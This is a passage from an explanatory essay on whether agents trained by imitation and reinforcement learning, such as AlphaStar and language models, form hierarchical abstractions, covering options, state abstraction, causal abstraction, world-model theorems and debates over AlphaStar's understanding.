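# Hierarchical abstractions in agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning, and whether they can be put into words

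## How agents are trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning

Many of today's strongest AI agents learn in two stages. In the first, imitation learning, they copy recorded behaviour, such as human players' games or text from the internet. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), they improve by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human StarCraft II players in 2019, learned this way, as did the Minecraft agent VPT and the language models behind current chatbots and coding assistants.

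People tend to organise long tasks in layers. A StarCraft player who wants to strengthen the economy decides to build more workers, and does so through a series of mouse clicks. Designers of agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning usually don't program such layers, and it is unclear whether they form anyway inside the neural network. If they do, it is also unclear whether a person could put them into words well enough for a listener to predict what the agent will do next. The answers depend a good deal on how the agents learn.

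### Policies, imitation and reward

A policy is a function that takes in the state of the environment and returns a probability for each available action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy maps each temperature to a probability of turning the heater on or off. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network whose parameters (written θ) are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The full state is often hidden, so the network's input is the history of its observations.

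Imitation learning needs a collection of recorded sequences of observations and actions. Training adjusts the network so that it gives a high probability to whatever the recorded player did next. In the notation of Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{recordings}} \sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}),$$

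where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_{1:t}$ is everything observed up to then. (Their version has a second term for predicting the next observation.) An action that the network predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss. One to which it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The formula contains no mention of winning, and the recordings carry no label for what the player was trying to achieve.

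When an agent is trained only by imitation, its errors can compound. Irpan, in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, explains that a small error takes the agent into a situation the expert seldom visited, where it has fewer examples to go on and makes a larger error. The errors keep growing until the agent's behaviour is nonsense. If the expected error per step is ε, the worst-case total over a task of $T$ steps grows as $T^2\varepsilon$, so the problem is more serious for long tasks.

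Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with the agent's own experience. The agent acts, collects reward, and adjusts its parameters so as to maximise the expected total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here π is the policy, $r$ the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the agent practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to, it can learn to recover from them. But it can't learn anything until it happens to get some reward, and an agent that begins with random actions in a complicated world may never get any. This is the main reason for training by imitation first.

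### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy each other's bases, all in real time and with much of the map hidden. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly $10^{26}$ possibilities. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained a network for each of the game's three races to predict the human's next action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the human ranking. They then trained each network further on 16,000 games won by very strong players.

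They also extracted a short summary of the player's strategy, called *z*, from each recording. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in order, and what appeared over the whole game. The network received *z* as an input most of the time, so it learned to play both with and without a requested style.

After training by imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of ranked human players. Irpan had not expected imitation to work at all in such a long game, though an earlier version had already reached Gold, the third of StarCraft's seven leagues. He guesses that it worked because a huge set of games by players of very mixed ability contains many mistakes, and so many examples of people recovering from them.

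In the second stage the reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. An agent that only plays its latest self can cycle through strategies, learning A to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. To avoid this, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against each other in a league. The main agents played against themselves and frozen copies of past players, most often the ones they found hardest to beat. Two kinds of exploiter agent trained to find weaknesses, one in the current main agents and the other in the league as a whole. Every agent started from the human-trained network, and the exploiters were periodically reset to it. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

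Throughout this stage the agents paid a penalty whenever their action probabilities departed from those of the human-trained policy. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. In its general form the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

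where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the imitated policy and β sets the price of leaving it.

In AlphaStar, the penalty preserves the variety of human strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. When it first tries aircraft, it handles them badly and loses, so reward alone pushes it back to ground units. Random experimentation has almost no chance of finding the thousands of correct steps that an air strategy needs. The policy trained on human play already contains rough versions of those steps, and the penalty stops RL from erasing them before the agent learns to win with them.

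The team tested the human contribution by adding it one piece at a time. Ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (RL only) | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitated policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary *z* | 1,540 |

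Starting AlphaStar's RL from the network trained on human data gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding a penalty for departing from that network gained another 380. These were shortened runs on one map with one pairing of races, and longer training might have changed the gaps. Still, much of the benefit of the human data came during the RL stage, not only before it. So any strategic idea found in the finished AlphaStar may well have come from human play and been preserved by the penalty.

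### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the observation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. Kobayashi and colleagues describe this as imitation learning from incomplete data, because the text contains what people wrote but not their goals, their state of mind or many of their intermediate steps.

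Supervised fine-tuning, the next step, is also imitation, but with better-chosen examples. According to Lambert, it uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it only to the response, not to the user's prompt. If asked for the capital of France, a model that has only been pretrained may continue with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned model answers "Paris".

The standard early example of this sequence is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI first fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good answers. Human raters then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts,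 using the reward model's score as the reward. A KL penalty at every token guarded against over-optimisation, in which the language model finds answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

Newer recipes keep this order but put far more into RL, often with rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that was given extra pretraining on code and a short round of fine-tuning to prepare it for RL on programming tasks. The small model in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) was fine-tuned in stages before RL, moving from science and mathematics to long agent tasks, with examples of up to 256,000 tokens. In *Navalia* (2026) the demonstrations came from a stronger model rather than from people, which makes it harder to say where any abstraction in the student came from. Lambert also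 describes several recent models whose makers train a set of specialists by fine-tuning and RL, then train one final model to match them, so a kind of imitation also follows RL.

The mathematics of the penalty is worth a closer look, because it bears on how much RL can add. For a fixed prompt $x$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

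*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that RL "tilts" the reference policy toward responses with high reward. Suppose the imitated model answers correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 1 the best policy is correct 23% of the time, and with β = 0.25 it is correct 86% of the time. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. Real networks give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so the formula rules out very little, but it shows why a strong penalty favours reweighting old behaviour over producing new behaviour.

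According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a language model's reference policy holds its fluency, its habit of following instructions, and its sense of which responses are reasonable. Without the penalty, the objective makes no reference to the original model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. In the experiments of *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), the penalty could reduce forgetting, but replaying the model's own past successes gave larger gains and less forgetting at the same learning rate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models whose developers left the penalty out, so we cannot assume that every language model stayed near its imitated starting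 point.

### Why hierarchy is in question

AlphaStar picks one game action at a time, and a language model picks one token at a time. Researchers have long thought that choosing one step at a time is not enough for tasks with thousands of steps. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent larger units of behaviour, such as "go to the door", to explore and plan with. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) were surprised that neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, had needed such units. They asked what inside the networks had taken the place of an explicit hierarchy.

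One possible answer is that the network has formed its own larger units. Imitation training encourages this because a purposeful player's next click is easier to predict for a network that has inferred the player's goal. Kobayashi and colleagues start from this hypothesis. The other possibility is that the network has no such units, and a very large number of good local reactions add up to what looks like a plan. Neither training objective can distinguish between these possibilities, since imitation scores single actions and reinforcement learning scores results.

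It also pays to be careful about the claim that nobody built hierarchy in. It is true of the actions. But AlphaStar's designers chose what went into *z*, and for part of training they rewarded agents for following a sampled *z*, which is a piece of high-level strategy supplied from outside. (In its ranked games against people, AlphaStar played without one.)

### Self-play agents as comparisons

Some famous agents skip imitation altogether. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which began with random moves and only the rules of the game. It learned by playing itself and overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It chose about 20,000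 actions in a game of about 45 minutes (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agents in AlphaStar's league also play each other, but AlphaStar does use imitation, because all of its agents descend from a network trained on human games.

Self-play agents are useful because they learn without human examples, so an idea that turns up in AlphaZero cannot be a copy of a human habit. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, by self-play and trained a second network of the same design on human games. The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The team suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a qualitatively different strategy.

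The comparison has limits. AlphaZero chooses each move with a tree search, which plays out possible continuations, so its play reflects planning that programmers built in. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. OpenAI Five had no search, but its designers wrote rules for buying items and rewarded intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, in effect hinting at subgoals.

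### Tools for looking inside a network

Watching an agent play only partly shows whether it is following a plan or producing many separate reactions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the network's internal activity, which researchers study with a few common tools.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both have a *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a recurrent network (one with a built-in memory) carries from each step to the next. Anything such a network retains from earlier in the game, including a plan if there is one, has to pass through the hidden state.

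Most language models are transformers, which process their input through a stack of layers. The *residual stream* is a list of numbers at each position in the text. Each layer reads from it and adds its result, so researchers can inspect or change it at any layer.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from this activity. Researchers record the activity in many situations, label each situation (for example, by which target the agent was heading for), and fit a weighted sum of the activity values to predict the label. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

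In an *intervention*, researchers change an agent's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Kobayashi and colleagues, for instance, add to the residual stream a correction that should send a simulated robot toward a chosen target. If the robot goes there, the altered activity has some control over where it heads.

Probes and targeted interventions of this sort require someone to guess the concept in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the situations in which it is active, though their interpretation can be wrong.

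## What abstraction and understanding mean for a trained agent

An abstraction leaves out detail. An agent can abstract from situations by responding to many of them in the same way, and from its own actions by choosing a whole course of action and working out the individual steps later. Reinforcement learning researchers have had exact definitions of both kinds of abstraction for about twenty years. They wrote them mainly for designers who wanted to build abstractions into agents, but the definitions also help to decide whether a network has formed abstractions that nobody built in. Understanding is harder to define, and much of the disagreement over whether trained agents have it comes from people using the word for different things.

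### State abstraction

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A state abstraction is a function φ that maps the states to a smaller set of abstract states. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the agent treats s₁ and s₂ as the same state.

Any sorting meets this definition, even a useless one such as sorting chess positions by whether the number of pawns is odd. An abstraction's usefulness depends on what information it keeps. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges earlier proposals into five grades, and a companion paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarises what each grade is good for. The table lists the grades from strictest to loosest. The "value" of an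 action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

| What merged situations must share | Is the best plan in the simplified problem also best in the original? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes |
| The value of every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
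| The best action only | Not always |

The strictest grade preserves the dynamics of the problem, and also goes by the name of bisimulation, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes. Two states may merge only if, for every action $a$ and every abstract state $\bar{s}$,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in\bar{s}}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in\bar{s}}P(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

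A small example shows how the loosest and strictest grades in the table differ. An agent stands at a fork. The upper path costs 1 coin and leads to room A, while the lower path is free and leads to room B. Each room has two doors. The left door leads to a dead end in both rooms. The right door leads from room A to a vault with 10 coins, and from room B to a cupboard with 1 coin. The best action is the same in both rooms, so we can merge them under the loosest grade, but not under the strictest, because the right door leads to different places with different rewards.

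The merged description is good enough for acting but not for planning. An agent that follows "Take the upper path, then the right door" earns 9 coins without distinguishing between the rooms. But an agent that plans its route from the merged description sees two paths to the same room, one of them with a toll, so it takes the free one and earns 1 coin.

A network that imitates an expert in this small world can reach a perfect score without telling the vault from the cupboard, since the expert always goes right in both. So even perfect imitation guarantees only the loosest grade. A network that must also predict the next observation or estimate future reward has to distinguish the two rooms.

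Walsh and colleagues give a similar case in a grid world whose states have four features: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. To preserve the optimal value of every action, an agent needs both coordinates and the colour. If it needs only the best action and its value, the coordinates are enough, and for the best action alone one coordinate will do. But standard planning methods that used this one coordinate found a worse policy. (Methods that search for a good policy directly may still succeed, they add.)

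All these grades require an exact match, which is too strict for a complicated game. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstraction can't merge any situations if no two are exactly alike, and they study approximate matching instead. So in practice, whether a network has a given state abstraction is a matter of degree.

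### Options

For abstraction over time, the standard definition comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a way of behaving that lasts for some number of steps. It has three parts:

- a start set *I*, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- an end condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

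Their example is opening a door. The agent may start this option whenever a door is present. It follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the agent recognises that the door is open. A single action also counts as an option, one that always ends after one step. An option's policy responds to what happens along the way, so an option is more flexible than a fixed list of actions.

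Options can make a search much smaller. Suppose a task has three subgoals, each of which takes ten moves to reach, and the agent has four possible moves at every step. There are $4^{30}$, or about $10^{18}$, sequences of thirty moves. If the agent instead chooses among five options, each of which runs until it reaches some subgoal, it has only $5^3 = 125$ sequences to consider.

The saving depends on the agent already having the right options. If it had to find them by trying sequences of ten moves, there would be $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible sequences to search for each option. The comparison also assumes a blind search, which an agent that starts from imitation avoids. The arithmetic shows why an agent would benefit from options, especially when it explores during RL, but it isn't evidence that a trained network has them.

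Sutton and colleagues draw out a consequence that is more useful for detecting options: an agent that follows options chooses its action based on both the state and the option under way, which depends on what happened earlier. For example, a robot might turn left at a corridor junction on the way to its charger and right on the way to the mailroom, even though the junction looks the same each time. Unless the agent can tell from its surroundings which option it is following, it has to keep track of the option internally. AlphaStar would do this in its hidden state. A language model can recompute the option at each step from the text so far.

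### When two levels form a hierarchy

An agent can react to abstract categories without having a hierarchy. A thermostat sorts temperatures into "too cold" and "warm enough", but it sorts them from scratch at every moment, and each category triggers a single action.

Two levels form a hierarchy when the upper one selects among options and the lower one chooses the actions that carry out the selected option. The upper choice has to last until an end condition is met, such as the completion of a building. It also has to affect behavior, so that a different choice in the same detailed situation would have led to different actions over many steps. Reaching the same subgoal by a new route after a disturbance is a good sign of this. For example, if a StarCraft agent loses the worker it sent to build a second base, it will send another if it is hierarchical, but if it has only learned to click in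 a certain order, it may carry on as if the base existed.

The upper level can often work from abstract states alone, though these can leave out information it needs, as they did at the fork. In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) showed which combinations of state abstractions and options keep some near-optimal policy available. In their construction, each option starts inside one abstract state and ends when the agent leaves it. If the abstract states are the rooms of a building, the options are ways of getting out of each room.

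Researchers can fit a hierarchy to an agent's behaviour whether or not the agent used one. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) recorded robots at work, grouped the observations into clusters, and built a state machine whose nodes stand for phases of the task. They used a criterion from automata theory, that two histories belong to the same node if they lead to the same behaviour under every possible continuation. The state machine supplied a rough action at each step, and a second network corrected it. With little training data, this two-level policy beat ordinary single-network policies by up to 27%. The researchers used GPT to name the phases from typical examples of each cluster, which gave labels such as "Hold".

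The phases come from the data, since nobody listed them beforehand, but the method always returns a state machine because its designers built it to. Pan and colleagues also extracted a state machine from the internal activity of a trained robot policy, and used it to build a smaller policy that did better on a standard test. This is good evidence that the internal activity contained the information in the state machine, but it doesn't show whether the original policy went through those phases or whether the state machine is a convenient summary of something messier.

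### Causal abstraction

To settle that, one has to compare the simple description with the network's workings. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the low-level causes of a network's output are known, because anyone with the network's files can read every weight and every number it computes. People still lack a simpler account, at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, and a way to check that this account is true of the network and isn't a "just-so" story.

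Their test needs an *alignment*. Each variable in the simple account gets its own group of neurons and a rule that translates the group's activity into a value of the variable. The analyst ignores any neurons left over. The simple model $H$ is then a causal abstraction of the network $L$ if two procedures always give the same result. In one, the analyst intervenes in the network, runs it and translates the outcome. In the other, the analyst translates the intervention first and makes it in the simple model:

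$$\tau(\text{outcome of } L \text{ under } i) = \text{outcome of } H \text{ under } \omega(i).$$

Here $i$ is an intervention in the network, ω translates interventions, and τ translates outcomes.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They built a small network by hand in which four neurons hold the result for the first pair and another four the result for the second.

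In the input *square, square; triangle, pentagon*, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". A researcher can run the network on another input whose first pair is *square, pentagon*, copy the activity of the four first-pair neurons, and paste it into the original run. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "true". If the network's answer also changes to "true", the network and the algorithm agree on that swap. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 such swaps for each of the two intermediate results. The proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which can describe networks that fit an algorithm only approximately.

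The same procedure could apply to a game-playing agent. The simple model might have a variable for which enemy base to attack and a rule that sends all units there. An analyst would copy the relevant activity from a game in which the agent attacked the northern base into a game in which its army was heading south, then watch where the army went over the next few minutes.

The choice of alignment poses a serious difficulty. Networks usually spread a concept over many neurons that also serve other purposes, so researchers first transform the activity into new coordinates and look for the variable there. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated this transformation can be, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be made to match any algorithm. They also demonstrated this on untrained language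 models with random weights. The task was to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. With a flexible enough transformation, the models agreed with the algorithm on 100% of swaps, although they couldn't do the task.

Most studies avoid the problem by restricting the analyst to linear transformations. This assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training went on, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match. It seems sensible to give a match more weight when the transformation behind it is simpler, and to use an untrained network as a control.

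### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Causal abstraction tests an idea that somebody already has. It gives no reason to expect that a network's high-level variables will be ones people would think of. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offered such a reason, the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the claim that, for most physical systems, a small summary is enough to predict their effects on anything far away. A litre of gas contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but to predict how it will push on a piston you need little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. The hypothesis is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide range of other learners, including neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, an abstraction found inside an agent will often be one that people already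 have a word for.

This claim is mostly about state abstraction, and it fits the stricter grades best. A summary that preserves the dynamics depends only on how the world works and on the rewards. A summary that preserves only the best action can be as odd as the single coordinate in the grid world, because it keeps whatever happens to distinguish one action from another.

Wentworth's hypothesis is hard to test on agents that began with imitation, because they may have copied human concepts. That is why researchers are interested in the human chess concepts they found in AlphaZero, which learned through self-play. Even so, AlphaZero and people could share concepts like material advantage because the rules of chess tightly constrain any good player. And a network that plays far better than people may rely on distinctions that no person has needed to draw.

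### Whether capable agents must model their world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a certain kind of general agent cannot be competent without learning how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that agents can do without such learning, because the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour can come from an agent that simply keeps reacting to it.

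The phrase "world model" has many uses, from video generators to learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Richens and colleagues use it specifically for an estimate, with a known limit on its error, of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent sees the full state. The agent is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as general if, for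 every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

From such an agent's choices alone, one can then work out every transition probability with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose a transition happens half the time, and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle goals made up of 101 subgoals, it reveals the transition's probability to within 0.1. If it can handle 10,001 subgoals, it reveals the probability to within 0.01. So even a rather unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

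The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.7 and the agent will try it ten times. The agent must choose between two goals, getting at most $r$ successes or getting more than $r$, and its first move shows which it picked. For $r = 6$, an optimal agent chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance. For $r = 7$, it switches to "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. An observer can infer the probability from the switching point, and the agent must have that information in some form to switch at the right place.

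Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They also tested their method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents there failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

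Two later papers loosen the assumptions and show how weak the conclusion can be. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and don't see the full state. When the state is partly hidden, an optimal agent can move at random after its first choice, and needs to know only which option is more likely to succeed. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suboptimal agent that chooses actions based on the current state and goal will always fall below the required standard at some depth. The paper replaces the general guarantee with separate guarantees for individual transitions. An agent that shops online might have an accurate model of the login step, on which everything else depends, and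 a poor model of pages it rarely needs.

None of this settles whether the agent's abstractions are hierarchical. The model that Richens and colleagues recover is a table of one-step probabilities between detailed states. An agent could hold such a table and plan one move at a time, without using options or grouping states. The theorem does involve subgoals, but they are parts of the goals that the experimenter gives the agent. The theorem also guarantees nothing about language, since the goals are logical formulas and the experimenter infers the model from the agent's moves. Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't establish that the agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows.

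The theorem also doesn't directly cover the agents described earlier. AlphaStar pursues one goal, winning, against opponents who differ from game to game and with most of the map hidden. A language model accepts a far wider range of goals, which brings it closer to the theorem's assumptions, but it works in a world that isn't finite or unchanging. The theorem makes it plausible that capable agents like these contain a good deal of information about their environments, but it doesn't prove this for any of them.

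### Three accounts of understanding

On the behavioural account, an agent understands a domain if it acts well across it, including in new situations. This view owes much to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that calling people intelligent describes how they are disposed to act, not a hidden process behind their actions. This standard is practical because competence is easy to measure.

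In the classic objection, from 1981, Ned Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. It would behave perfectly and understand nothing. No such list could exist, since even thirty moves with four choices each give about $10^{18}$ sequences, so any real system needs a more compact method. But that method might still be a large collection of local rules. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies to any policy that is good enough, however the agent computes it. Even a giant lookup table would "contain" a world model in their sense.

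On the mechanistic account, whether an agent understands a task depends on how it produces its behaviour. It understands the shape task if it checks each pair and compares the results. Researchers can test this with causal abstraction, and Block's machine fails the test because it has no intermediate results to swap. But the account seems too broad. A pocket calculator carries out the correct algorithm for addition, and few people would say it understands numbers. Defenders of the account can reply that understanding requires a rich set of intermediate variables that the agent uses for many different purposes. I think the calculator does lack this, but the reply leaves no sharp boundary between agents that understand and agents that don't.

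On the explanatory account, to understand why something happens is to be able to explain it. This requires more than either of the other accounts and comes closest to what a teacher looks for in a student. The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation lets you answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Alison Hills adds that people who understand why something is so can put the reason in their own words and apply it to a similar case.

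People often can't explain their own skills. Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Riding a bicycle, for example, is hard to explain. Just as often, people give explanations that are wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that had little to do with what had actually influenced them. An agent might likewise have excellent abstractions but no way to express them, as with AlphaStar, which produces only game actions. Or it might give a fluent account that has no connection with how it acts, which is the worry with language models.

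### Five separate claims

Since each account picks out something real, it is more productive to ask which of several narrower claims is true of a given agent:

1. The agent performs well.
2. Its network encodes a certain concept.
3. The agent uses that concept when it chooses actions.
4. One high-level variable governs many low-level actions.
5. A description in words lets a listener predict the agent's choices.

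An agent can perform well while grouping situations very coarsely, as in the example of the fork. It can also encode a concept without using it. For example, a network's activity may carry information about the colour of the sky simply because the sky was in the picture. To show that the agent uses a concept, researchers need an intervention.

An agent can use a concept without organising its behaviour hierarchically. A StarCraft agent might check at every step whether enemy aircraft are near and shoot upwards if they are. An intervention would confirm that it uses the concept, but each check affects only the next action. To show that one variable controls many actions, a researcher has to change it once and see a long, coordinated change in behaviour that continues until the subgoal is reached or abandoned. Tests for planning inside networks build on the same idea.

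How well a description predicts an agent's behavior is partly independent of the agent's internal structure. "It always attacks the weakest unit" might predict an agent's choices very well even if the network has no variable for weakness and chooses its targets using hundreds of small rules. Conversely, an agent could have a clean internal variable that governs whole phases of a game but has no equivalent in any human language.

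To test a description fairly, a researcher has to give it to some people but not others, then ask both groups to predict what the agent will do in new situations. The group without the description is needed because a strong chess player can guess many of a strong program's moves without help. If the people with the description predict better, the abstraction can be put into words, at least for people with their background. Experiments that teach an agent's concepts to grandmasters come close to this test, though a grandmaster may grasp from a few words and examples what a beginner could not.

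## Evidence from play and from unfamiliar situations

The simplest way to look for high-level abstractions is to watch an agent play. An agent that wins long games, adapts to its opponent and copes with situations it never met in training may seem to have a plan. People had plenty of AlphaStar games to watch, and they soon disagreed about what they had seen.

### AlphaStar's results

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on StarCraft II's public matchmaking system at three stages of training. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents didn't know they were facing a program. To keep the games fair, the team gave it a camera view like a human player's and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds.

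| Stage | Rating | Place among human players |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,699 (average of three races) | Top 16% |
| After 27 days of RL | Still rising when the test stopped | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days of RL | 6,275 (Protoss), 6,048 (Terran), 5,835 (Zerg) | Top 0.15% on average |

The team stopped the test of the middle version early because AlphaStar was no longer anonymous after 50 games, so its true rank was probably higher than the top 0.5%. The final version ranked among roughly the top 135 of about 90,000 active players on the European server.

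Under the game's rating model, the chance that a player rated $r_1$ beats one rated $r_2$ is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{568}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The final version's average rating was some 2,350 points above that of the imitation-only version. Taken literally, the formula gives the imitation-only version less than one win in 10,000 games between them.

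Speed of action doesn't explain much of this strength. In shortened training runs, agents with half the usual limit on actions reached an Elo rating of 1,536, compared with 1,540 under the usual limit. Removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have used more of their training to refine their control of units and less to learn varied strategies.

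The AlphaStar team also trained 17 opponents to follow particular human strategies, such as building flying units early, and kept these opponents out of the league. AlphaStar did better against them as training went on. This is some evidence of general strategic skill, though AlphaStar had begun by copying human games and may have met similar strategies there. The team acknowledged that the public games didn't measure how easily an opponent could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

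### The argument over AlphaStar's understanding

*AlphaStar* (orthonormal, 2019), posted on the forum LessWrong a few days after the paper appeared, called the result impressive but argued that it was missing something important. To win at all in such a large game, AlphaStar must have learned concepts such as "construct building P", "attack unit Q" and "stay out of the range of unit R". But orthonormal saw no causal thinking of the form "if I did X then they could do Y" that would lead it to choose a better move. Instead, its choices improved through league training. When some agent discovered Y, agents that did X began to lose, and training replaced X with something else.

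The main example was the placement of buildings. In one game AlphaStar trapped the units it was producing by placing its factories around them. Terran buildings can fly, so it could have freed the units at once by lifting one off. Instead it destroyed one of the buildings, then began rebuilding it before the units had left.

orthonormal also thought that AlphaStar scouted badly and rarely changed its strategy in response to what it found. Its Zerg agents relied on early attacks, which are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. As a result, its Terran and Protoss agents had never practised against a Zerg player who builds up for a long game.

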